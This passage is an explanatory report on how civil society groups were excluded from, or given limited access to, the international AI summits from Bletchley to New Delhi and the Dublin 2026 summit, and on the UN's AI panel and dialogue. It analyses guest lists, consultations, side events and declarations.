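# Civil society exclusion and transparency in international AI summits and UN AI processes

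## The AI summits, the UN processes and what it means for a meeting to be closed

Since 2023, governments have discussed how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) in two new international settings. One is a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, each run by its host government. The other is at the United Nations (UN), which has set up expert panels on AI and an annual forum open to all 193 member states. Older bodies such as the G7 and the OECD also work on AI.

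Neither the summits nor the UN forum makes law. The summits end in declarations by governments and in voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that no law or treaty enforces. The UN forum ends in a summary by its chairs. These texts can still have effects later, so it matters who is present when governments and companies settle the wording. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments got AI companies to promise to present plans for managing risk. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from Oxford by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), credits the summit pledges with giving the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI something to build on.

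Civil society groups say they are mostly excluded from international AI summits. These groups are organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, trade unions, consumer bodies, charities and the Algorithmic Justice League, a US group that campaigns against bias in AI systems. Before the 2026 summit, the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, wrote that hosts typically run these events by invitation and keep the second day for closed talks between governments and companies, with "a vanishingly small minority" of civil society at the table.

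Academics are a separate group from civil society, although official guest lists tend to merge the two. The Bletchley list, published as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 entries under "Academia and civil society". They include the Algorithmic Justice League, but also the University of Oxford, a British government agency that funds research, and a human rights commission of the African Union. The number of civil society groups on the list is therefore lower than 46.

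### The summit series

Four summits have taken place and a fifth has a date.

- Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023. The UK convened the AI Safety Summit to discuss the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. About 150 representatives came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).
- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024. South Korea and the UK co-hosted a smaller meeting, partly online, with three priorities that the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists as safety, innovation and inclusivity. The participants list, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has 50 governments and organisations on it but no headcount.
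- Paris, 10–11 February 2025. France hosted the AI Action Summit with India as co-chair, on five themes that the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives as public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. More than 1,000 people took part, from over 100 countries, by the count in CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank.
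- New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and put the sharing of AI's benefits at the centre of the declaration. The Indian government's figure, in Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), is about 600,000 attendees in person and delegations from more than 100 countries.
- Geneva, 21–22 June 2027. Switzerland wants to press the question of how everyone, developing countries included, can take part in AI, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported when a Swiss minister announced the dates. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

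The summits' attendance figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Bletchley's 150 is the number of people in the summit's sessions. New Delhi's 600,000 is the number admitted over six days, and it does not show how many had access to the negotiations on the declaration. CSIS gives a lower figure for Bletchley, saying that the UK capped attendance at 100, but the host counted 150 after the event and was better placed to know.

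The series has no charter, no permanent secretariat (the standing staff who would keep records and organise the next meeting) and no membership rules. Velasco and colleagues, who held a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, describe even the choice of host as ad hoc. Each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. After the New Delhi summit, some of the same researchers still found informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an improvised secretariat (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*).

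In the 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues argue that the summits' loose format helped bring in heads of government, because a host could shape the event around its own interests, and that fixed rules might have put some of them off. But the format and results vary from one summit to the next, and the declared theme has gone from safety to action to impact in little more than two years. An outside organisation that attends one summit has no right to a place at the next. The Algorithmic Justice League is on the Bletchley list but not the Seoul list, and the lists do not show whether it declined an invitation or never received one.

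### The UN sequence

The UN track and the summits began within a few days of each other, and each step in the UN track has built on the one before.

- Advisory Body, October 2023. Six days before Bletchley opened, the UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. In its final report it recommended a new policy dialogue at the UN.
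- Global Digital Compact, September 2024. In this agreement on digital policy, which forms part of a wider text called the Pact for the Future, member states decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance.
- Resolution 79/325, 26 August 2025. The General Assembly, the UN body in which every member state has a vote, set the terms for both by consensus. The text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), leaves out military uses of AI.
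- Scientific Panel, February 2026. The Assembly appointed 40 experts for three years to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Their task is to summarise existing research once a year without prescribing policy, and their preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026.
- Global Dialogue, 6–7 July 2026. The first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, drew over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the event. The second will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

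Geneva appears in both lists, but the Dialogue of July 2026 and the summit of June 2027 are separate events with different organisers. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* shows that the thousand organisations at the Dialogue include companies, universities and international bodies, so the figure does not measure civil society alone.

### What a mandate changes

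Each summit is held by decision of one government, which can widen or narrow the guest list or change the subject without anyone's permission. The UN Dialogue was created by a text the General Assembly adopted, which limits the organisers on many points. The Assembly limited each session to two days, chose the cities for the first two, and required two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Changing those terms takes another Assembly decision.

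A group turned away from the Dialogue can quote the founding text to the organisers, since it calls for "open, transparent and inclusive discussions" that involve "all relevant stakeholders". At a summit, an excluded group can only appeal to the host's goodwill. The founding text does not give groups a right to attend, though. To register for the first Dialogue, a non-governmental organisation had to upload a signed nomination letter. Individuals without an organisation could not take part, and the United Nations made every registration subject to review by the organisers.

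The UN mandates can also run out, and the Assembly may decide at a review due in its 2027–28 session whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. In July 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a discussion of that summer's AI meetings. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), participants pointed out that the Panel has three years, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. The summits have no expiry date and last as long as some government wants to host them.

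Arguments about both tracks often use the terms "multilateral" and "multistakeholder". A process is multilateral when states make the decisions, even if others attend. The adoption of resolution 79/325 is an example, since only member states had a say in the decision. A process is multistakeholder when companies, civil society, academics and technical experts have a recognised role alongside governments. At the first Dialogue, for instance, a member state and a stakeholder representative co-chaired each of the four thematic discussions.

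A single process can be multilateral at one stage and multistakeholder at another. A multilateral decision created the Dialogue, its sessions are partly multistakeholder, and in 2027 its co-chairs will hold consultations between governments on priorities for AI governance. Summits can be mixed too. Researchers and charities attended sessions in Paris, but the 61 signatories of the final declaration were countries and regional blocs. When an organiser calls a meeting "multistakeholder", the label may therefore apply to only some of its stages.

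### Four questions about openness

A closed meeting is one that only invited people may attend and whose discussion is not published. Many meetings meet only one of these conditions. Arguments about whether a summit was "open" often go wrong because one side is talking about who could attend and the other about what was published.

1. Who may attend? Entry may be by invitation, by accreditation (formal approval for an organisation to attend) or free to anyone who turns up.
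2. Who may speak? 
3. What do the organisers publish, and when?
4. Who influences the decision?

As a meeting grows, a smaller share of those attending can speak. If each of the thousand organisations at the first Dialogue had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken fifty hours, longer than the two-day event itself. Small meetings also limit who speaks. The hosts of the leaders' session in Seoul planned to ask "a limited number of participants" to report on the promises made at Bletchley, according to the programme, which was also published as the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

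Organisers may publish an agenda beforehand, drafts during the talks, a live stream, a transcript, or just a few pages afterwards. The Dialogue produces a co-chairs' summary, which the two chairs write without negotiating the text with the states present. Some meetings publish the substance but withhold the names. The Brookings discussion ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it, so Tanner and colleagues report the points made without attributing them.

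Influence is the hardest of the four to observe. Much of it comes before the meeting, through agenda-setting, the choice of which questions the meeting will take up and which texts it will work from. Organisers often cite consultation figures as evidence of influence. The United Nations received 1,532 written submissions before the first Dialogue and says that they informed the agenda. That figure shows that many people could send in their views, but evidence of influence would have to identify a topic or sentence that changed because of a submission.

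The Bletchley summit was closed in some ways and open in others. Attendance was closed, since the UK chose the guests. Guests joined roundtables, a format that gives each of them a fair chance to speak. The UK was also fairly open about publishing information. It released its five objectives two months ahead and the names of the attending organisations on the eve of the summit. At the end of the first day's talks, the UK government published *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises each roundtable. These summaries were drawn up with the chairs and are much less complete than a transcript.

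On the second day, leaders and companies agreed a plan for testing the safety of new AI models, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The parties are ten countries, the European Union and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately). No civil society organisation is a party, although the UK government says civil society representatives met the leaders and developers that same day. Those representatives may have influenced someone at that meeting or in the consultations before the summit, but the published papers don't show whether they did.

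## How summit hosts choose whom to invite

The British government could invite whomever it wanted to the Bletchley summit. Preparations began in early September 2023, when two representatives of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, Jonathan Black and the technology investor Matt Clifford, opened talks with other countries and leading AI developers. The Irish minister who attended told parliament that Ireland's invitation came from the British technology minister, Michelle Donelan (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann Debate*, 2023).

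The UK government said it wanted to keep numbers small and to choose governments, researchers, companies and civil society groups that had "already done thinking in this area". According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Clifford said on X that there would be about 100 places, split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. He said the only companies invited would be those building the most powerful models, because these were the ones that needed scrutiny.

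Criteria like these leave the host a lot of discretion, since thousands of people had already thought about advanced AI by 2023. The wording favours specialists in the host's chosen subject over organisations that represent the people affected. The UK also applied its rule for companies loosely. Sony, the security firm Trail of Bits and the British technology trade association techUK were on the list, though none of them was building the most powerful models.

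### Who was on the Bletchley list

The list that the UK published on 31 October 2023 has 120 entries, all of them governments or organisations rather than named people. It includes 27 governments (28 with the UK, which did not list itself), 7 international organisations, 40 entries under industry and 46 under "Academia and civil society".

Classifying the 46 takes some judgement. Twenty-four are universities, national academies or research institutes. Responsible AI UK belongs with them because it is a research programme run by universities. Another four are neither academic bodies in the usual sense nor civil society: the British research funding agency, the African Union's human rights commission, the Technology Innovation Institute (funded by the government of Abu Dhabi) and Cohere for AI (then the research arm of the AI company Cohere).

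That leaves 18 civil society organisations, or 15% of the entries. They are the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Alignment Research Center, Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI, Centre for the Governance of AI, Collective Intelligence Project, Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation, Real ML, Partnership on AI, Open Philanthropy, Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment and RAND Corporation.

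A definition of civil society limited to charities and campaigners might exclude the three big think tanks (Brookings, Carnegie and RAND), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded. That would reduce the count to 13. A broader definition could raise it to 21 by moving Apollo Research, EleutherAI and Omidyar Group out of industry, where the UK listed them. The first two were research non-profits at the time, and the third combines philanthropy with investment. Depending on the definition, the ratio of industry to civil society ranges from just under two to one to about three to one.

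At least five of the 18 work mainly on extreme risks, the summit's subject: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. The list includes no trade unions or consumer organisations. Almost all of the 18 are American or British; the clear exception is Concordia AI, in Beijing. Half of the 40 industry entries also have their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

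A shortage of space can't fully explain the gaps in the guest list. The government planned for around 100 participants, but about 150 representatives came, so it could exceed the limit when it wanted to.

### The open letter and the government's answer

On 30 October, a day before the list came out, more than 100 signatories told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". Three British organisations coordinated the letter: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. The TUC described the signatories as more than 100 civil society organisations. Adam Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, described them as organisations, experts and campaigners, so there may have been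 fewer organisations than the TUC said.

Amnesty International, Privacy International and some very large union federations signed. One federation, the International Trade Union Confederation, represents 191 million workers in 167 countries, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

The signatories wrote that the UK had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They wanted to take part as equals, both at the summit and in the work after it. They also objected that the summit was about remote, speculative dangers from systems whose makers were helping to shape the rules. They wanted governments to discuss harms that were already happening, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and biometric surveillance.

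Complaints about the guest list are separate from complaints about the agenda, because a host can fix either without fixing the other. The Bletchley hosts could have invited a dozen unions and still left dismissal by algorithm off the programme, or added that topic without changing the guest list.

Some of the complaints came from organisations that had been invited. AI Now and Mozilla both signed the letter, and the guest list includes AI Now and the Mozilla Foundation. On the first day of the summit, twelve civil society and academic attendees published a joint statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wrote that the UK had invited "only a small subset" of the civil society organisations working on AI, and that their own views were therefore those of "a limited few". They asked governments to include more people, particularly from outside the richer countries,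 and to prioritise regulating existing harms. One of the signatories, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is also concerned about extreme risks.

The closest the UK government came to replying was a summary of the pre-summit consultations, dated 31 October, which did not mention the letter. On access, the government pointed to 24 outside events, most attended by a minister, and to the hundreds of people and organisations who took part. Donelan had also held a roundtable with civil society groups, and members of the public could question Clifford on X and Donelan on LinkedIn.

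The government had defended the agenda before the letter appeared. It accepted that bias, misinformation and job losses were real risks, but thought existing work at home and in bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe was a better way to address them. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said that people needn't lose sleep over existential risks right now, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if those risks materialised.

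I find nothing unreasonable in a two-day meeting having a narrow subject.

 The defence does depend, though, on those other bodies giving unions and rights groups the access that they lacked at Bletchley.

The consultations are a weaker answer to the complaint about access. The government published the summit's five objectives before it began inviting outside views, and the last of the four official events took place on 25 October, a week before the summit opened. The Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK hosted the events, and all four also had places at the summit. The British Academy's event was a private roundtable, according to the page that carries its *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*. Participants across the consultations raised bias, jobs and disinformation, but the government's summary doesn't attribute these views to anyone, so readers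 can't tell how many people held them or whether officials changed anything as a result.

Groups that were not invited to the roundtables at Bletchley could speak at other events, but doing so did not get anyone into the roundtables. The letter's three coordinators spoke at the AI and Society Forum in London on 31 October. The AI Fringe, a programme of events with partners from civil society, academia and industry, aimed to include communities that discussions of AI safety had tended to leave out. Mercedes Bunz, an academic quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, thought the Fringe was a success and liked seeing Google DeepMind take part alongside small research groups.

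Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, thought critics were making the wrong comparison. "The alternative was not a better event – the alternative was nothing", he said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023). That is a fair defence of holding the summit but a weaker defence of the guest list, since including one union among 150 people would hardly have put the event at risk.

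### Fewer places at Seoul

South Korea and the UK also published a list for Seoul, which allows the same count. The table sorts both lists the same way.

| Type of body | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 (28 with the UK) | 20 |
| International organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Universities, academies and research institutes | 24 | 4 |
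| Civil society | 18 | 5 |
| State or company bodies listed under "Academia and civil society" | 4 | 0 |
| Total entries | 120 | 50 |

Every group shrank. The number of governments fell by less than a third, companies by just over half, and civil society entries by nearly three quarters, which reduced civil society's share of the list from 15% to 10%. The Ada Lovelace Institute, Carnegie, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute returned, but the list still included no trade union. The only new civil society organisation was Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises public testing of AI systems.

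Some of this comes from the format. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes a "mini summit", with a second conference, the AI Global Forum, running in the same place with mostly the same participants. The numbers are also so small that three more invitations to civil society would have brought its share back to about 15%.

Access also differed between sessions. The hosts planned to invite "a select number of global industry leaders" to the opening session with heads of government, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024). The UK government programme mentions civil society only in describing the ministers' session the following day.

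The agenda, by contrast, moved closer to what critics wanted. Cantwell-Corn told Computer Weekly for its *AI Seoul Summit review* that the main improvement was a wider view of risk that included more of the known harms. But Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body with a place at both summits, said that the lack of unions and civil society had "not necessarily been remedied". The lists support this, even though governments promised in the Seoul Declaration to include a wide range of stakeholders in discussions of AI.

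### How far a head count can be trusted

A complete attendee list is good evidence of who was absent. If it includes no unions, no union was there to speak for its members, even if the host calls the summit inclusive. The list is much weaker evidence of how much influence each attendee had.

One problem with the participant lists is that they count organisations inconsistently. The Bletchley list has separate entries for the University of Oxford, its internet institute and its school of government. Google and Google DeepMind have separate entries at Bletchley but share one at Seoul. Neither list shows how many people each organisation sent, but most of the 121 organisations at Bletchley must have sent only one, since about 150 people attended.

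The labels are also inconsistent. The Technology Innovation Institute is listed under "Academia and civil society" at Bletchley and among the companies at Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) states that China's representatives at Seoul included civil society. The only Chinese organisation on the list that might fit is Concordia AI, which calls itself a social enterprise and is very different from a trade union or a rights group.

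Attendance lists do not cover meetings held before a summit. A week before Seoul, Donelan met more than 50 senior business representatives at an event run by techUK (2024). Most of their firms would not have counted as summit participants, but they had access to the minister while the UK was preparing for it. Civil society also had a meeting with Donelan before Bletchley, so both groups had this kind of access. We cannot judge which meeting had more effect by counting the guests at either summit.

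### Dublin, October 2026

The summits in Paris and New Delhi were far larger, but the invitation-only format is still in use. Ireland used it for the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, which was outside the summit series. The event was part of Ireland's presidency of the Council of the European Union, and its theme was European competitiveness.

A single ministry, Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, was in charge of the summit, and attendance was by invitation only, according to its *International AI Summit* site. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *International AI Summit* page listed political leaders, chief executives, investors, innovators and academics as attendees but did not mention civil society. Minutes in the department's *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum* (2026) show that officials prepared the event with IDA Ireland, the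 state agency that attracts foreign companies.

Liz Carolan (2026) reports in *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* that the government had still not published the guest list five days before the summit, which about 1,500 people were due to attend. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the Bletchley count, so Carolan, who writes for Tech Policy Press and once founded a group campaigning for tighter standards in the technology industry, counted speakers on the official agenda instead. Executives from companies and business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots (82%). Three European commissioners, the Irish prime minister and three other Irish ministers had seven, and a trade unionist had one. The agenda included no civil society organisations and, despite the earlier promise, no academics.

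Ireland had advertised a showcase for business, so it is not very surprising that most speakers came from business. The same share would be more troubling at a summit on safety. But the programme also covered work, health and trustworthy AI, and the health panel included four companies but no patients or health authorities.

Several organisations had pressed for invitations. In April, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), a state body with a formal role under the EU's AI Act, used its *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026) to ask for rights experts among the speakers and guests, and offered to suggest names. Two months later, having received no answer, its director, Deirdre Malone, wrote again in *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (2026). Trade unions took their complaint to the press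 in July, and the Financial Services Union called on the minister to invite unions immediately.

In early September there was still no worker on the programme, according to *GSG 26-26 Workers' AI Counter Summit* (2026), a notice from the Communications Workers' Union. The organisers then gave the union half of a ten-minute slot, which it shared with an employers' group. They did so after members of parliament had challenged the minister at a committee hearing, according to Carolan's *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash* (2026). The order of events suggests that parliament succeeded where letters had failed, though the unions' public complaints may well have prompted the members' questions. It also helped that the Irish unions went public three months ahead, whereas the open letter to Sunak came two days before Bletchley, when the guest list was almost final.

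The union's technology branch had meanwhile organised its own event, the Workers' AI Counter Summit, at the union's Dublin headquarters on 10 and 11 October. Participants included Oxfam and ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that had also signed the 2023 letter. Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026) covered a similar meeting, on AI and inequality, that critics of the G7 had held in Geneva that June. At a counter-summit the excluded groups choose the agenda and the speakers, but no government has to respond to what they say. They can also win publicity, and *In Dublin, tech workers raise concerns about AI* (Rubin, 2026) covered the Dublin event for American radio.

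On 14 October, delegates walked past a picket line and a group of protesters, then through two rounds of security checks. The picket was part of a national public sector strike unrelated to AI. The protesters objected to the summit, and carried placards about the environmental, social and military effects of AI. Inside, where there was also a trade show, the government launched a "Dublin Declaration" on trusted, safe and sovereign AI in Europe.

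The government also disclosed, in reply to a parliamentary question from Sinéad Gibney, an opposition member of the committee that had challenged the minister, that it had set aside €341,000 for the summit from its EU presidency budget. The reply did not cover what the two other state agencies involved had paid.

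## Access inside the larger summits in Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

The summits in Paris and New Delhi were much bigger than those at Bletchley and Seoul, and New Delhi admitted the general public. A bigger summit does not necessarily give outsiders more access to decisions, because it tends to be several events under one name. Leaders may meet on a day when the site is closed to most visitors, while officials negotiate the declaration elsewhere. An organisation can therefore run an official session without meeting the people who write the declaration. Hosts can also consult the public so late, or on such a broad question, that the answers are unlikely to change the wording.

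*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but still leave it out of agenda-setting and decisions. Its four authors work for the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and academics, and for a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Both organisations ran events around the New Delhi summit, so they saw the process first-hand, but they also have an interest in a bigger role for groups like theirs.

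### Paris: a wide consultation and a restricted summit

France brought outside organisations into the preparations. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, led a steering committee, and five working groups covered the summit's themes. The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reports 700 "stakeholders" in the working groups.

The steering committee included governments and non-governmental members such as the Partnership on AI. The Australian government, a committee member, wrote in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* that the committee and working groups "led the summit outcomes". In the Partnership's *The AI Action Summit*, its committee member described regular consultations in the working groups and open calls for ideas.

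Committee seats gave the non-governmental members a chance to influence the agenda, but it's unclear how much they changed it. Hickok and colleagues say only that the committee and the working groups had "variable impact".

France also supported an online public consultation, which five organisations ran in partnership with the French Presidency. They included Make.org, which runs online consultations, and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. From 16 September to 4 November 2024, they asked people, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" Participants could submit proposals and vote on other people's.

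The organisers' report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), gives a total of 11,661 participants, 121,325 votes and 575 proposals, of which the organisers validated 502. That works out at about ten votes per participant, and most participants wrote nothing themselves. (The online results page with the same title gives 649 proposals but the same numbers of participants and votes.)

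The organisers picked out 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones. The popular idea backed by the most proposals (34) was to monitor the spread of AI and keep it under human control. Participants also supported restricting AI to certain uses and harmonising ethical rules worldwide. They disagreed about using AI in schools and in public policy, and about a proposal to stop using AI altogether. Because participants were self-selected, their votes can't be taken as a measure of public opinion.

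In parallel, The Future Society consulted over 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents, as it describes in *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The organisers drew five priorities from the consultations, each with specific proposals. They presented the priorities at the OECD's headquarters on 9 December, two months before the summit, according to their announcement, *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*.

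The organisers had promised to pass the results of the citizens' consultation to the summit's working groups, so the public had a way to contribute to the preparations. Comparing the proposals with the final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published on a government website, is one way to look for the consultation's effects.

| What the consultations proposed | Closest match in the Paris statement |
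|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI risks | Support for the UN's scientific panel |
| A task force on disruption to the labour market | A network of observatories on AI and work |
| An "AI Commons" initiative and a charter for public interest AI | A platform and incubator for public interest AI |
| A sustainability ranking of AI models and mandatory efficiency standards | An observatory on AI's energy use, with no mandatory standards |
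| New mechanisms for including civil society | A general call for inclusive dialogue, with no mechanism |
| A report card on companies' commitments and clear thresholds for oversight | No match |

The statement overlaps a fair amount with the consultation's proposals, but this is weak evidence of influence. UN member states agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024, the month the consultation opened, so the statement would probably have mentioned it anyway. Work and public service AI were already themes of the summit. The proposals that would have put pressure on companies or given civil society a formal role did worst.

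Better evidence would be a reply from the hosts explaining which proposals they accepted and why they rejected the others. When the organisers presented the results, Bouverot thanked the participants and welcomed their call to action, but did not discuss individual proposals.

Before the summit, more than 40 signatories signed a letter asking for a duty to reply. One of them, Data Privacy Brasil, published it as *Global AI governance*. The signatories valued the consultation, but wrote that hosts usually listen to civil society only "once the decisions have been taken". They also asked for funding, a permanent seat at the table, and open and transparent selection of civil society representatives.

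Data Privacy Brasil overcounts the signatories when it describes them as more than 40 civil society organisations. The letter has 43 names, but about a third are academics and two organisations appear twice. That leaves about 25 organisations, including the rights group AlgorithmWatch and ANEC, which represents European consumers in the setting of technical standards. The request is reasonable with either count, because publishing reasons for accepting or rejecting proposals would have taken France some staff time but required no extra seats in the hall.

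France restricted entry to the main summit at the Grand Palais. A month beforehand, *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, predicted that a third of the participants would come from civil society, a much larger share than at Bletchley. With 1,000 participants, that would have been more than 300 people. The forecast may have counted academics as civil society.

Some well-known civil society figures did attend the Paris summit. Ali Knott, a New Zealand academic, gave a seminar on what he called "The Summit for big cheeses". His slides, *Paris AI Summit summary*, name people from the Future of Life Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute. All three organisations had also been on the Bletchley list. This fits the letter's complaint that hosts keep choosing the most established organisations, although a few names aren't enough to establish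 who else attended.

Organisations without a place at the Grand Palais could still take part in a week of side events, which according to the Partnership on AI involved thousands of people and hundreds of organisations. CSIS thought these events lively enough to count as a separate summit. That separation was a problem for anyone who wanted to influence the official one.

The wider format had some effect on the debate. People interviewed for Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* agreed that Paris had opened more room for competing visions of AI, even if those visions might not win.

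### New Delhi: open to the public, closed on the main day

India went further than France. Before the summit, it set up expert groups and working groups, and published the working groups' results online. It accredited other organisations' pre-summit events and included sessions by civil society groups in the main programme. It was also the first host to admit the public.

Participation from poorer countries also grew, partly because outside organisations paid for it. The two organisations behind the "participation paradox" article run a joint project, Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI). In the months before the summit, they held meetings in cities including Oslo, Buenos Aires, Cape Town and Geneva. According to the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*, the project then supported travel to New Delhi for about four dozen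 academics and civil society experts.

On 16 February MAP-AI held a forum there for nearly 300 people from universities and civil society. The next day more than 400 people, including representatives of governments and companies, attended its public event. India recognised the public event as an official satellite of the summit.

The Indian organisers presented their summit as a way to democratise AI, and its size is their best evidence. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the official total of 600,000 as "recorded participants". That may not mean 600,000 different people, because someone who came on three days could be counted three times. Even a much lower number would make New Delhi by far the largest summit in the series.

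On the fourth day, 19 February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to an audience that included heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues report that the organisers did not allow civil society to attend that day. Alanoca and Okolo, writing for the Brookings Institution, report the same complaint from Alondra Nelson, who formerly directed the White House's science office. Nelson approved of the open entry but said civil society had been shut out of the main discussions on the day the chief executives of the big technology companies attended.

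Security can't be the whole reason for excluding civil society from the site on 19 February, when dozens of leaders were visiting. The organisers found a safe way to admit executives and could have vetted twenty people from rights groups and unions in the same way. Members of civil society could reach one another all week, but the exclusion took away their best chance to question heads of government and chief executives together.

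The agenda published before the summit showed a similar pattern. Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, analysed its 793 public events in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026). He reports that government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%.

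That leaves about a quarter, or roughly 200 events, for universities, civil society and everyone else. This is probably more than the entire programme at Bletchley, but the status of the sessions mattered more than their number. Gupta found a roundtable for chief executives and a plenary for leaders, but nothing of similar rank for unions, human rights defenders or marginalised communities. He also ran what he calls a rough keyword search and found that words such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level sessions.

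Gupta, a critic of the Indian government, published the analysis the day before the summit opened, so it describes the plan rather than what speakers said. An event organised by a ministry may also have had independent speakers. A count of speakers, like the one Carolan made in Dublin, would be a useful check.

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* went further and called strong engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights "woefully absent from the start". The MAP-AI events and the accredited sessions show that civil society was present at the summit, but the criticism is consistent with Gupta's analysis if it refers to how little attention the official programme paid to rights.

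The last step was the declaration, which Hickok and colleagues say more than 90 countries signed. They welcome much of its content, including wider access to AI resources and support for innovation that meets local needs. The declaration also endorses multistakeholder cooperation. But they find it weak on human rights and say it has no way to track whether countries keep their promises.

Participation from poorer countries may have helped to put access to AI resources in the declaration, but India had its own reasons to want that theme and had built the summit around it. Hickok and colleagues, who were well placed to notice a connection, conclude that the wider participation did little to link academic and civil society discussions to the decisions. India published its working groups' output, but readers would also need the successive drafts of the declaration to see whether that output affected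 the wording.

### What side events can do

Events outside the official programme have become more established as the summits have grown. Alanoca and Okolo cite several in New Delhi, including AI Safety Connect, the Global South AI Research Colloquium and the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS). They see these as increasingly formal spaces for people working on AI ethics and safety, especially those the main agenda leaves out.

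At side events, smaller organisations can meet funders, compare experiences and agree on common demands, and officials sometimes come to listen. A rights group may well gain more from a day at these events than from three minutes at an official session.

As with the counter-summit in Dublin, though, no government has to respond to a side event, so it is a poor substitute for a seat. Even an official session is easy to ignore if the organisers give it a poor time or location. Nelson made her criticism on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last slot of the last day, in a distant room.

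Hickok and colleagues want "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society discuss the same questions in the same room. This would let civil society organisations put their objections to ministers before the declaration is final, though it would not give them a vote on it.

### Geneva: many promises of inclusion, few details

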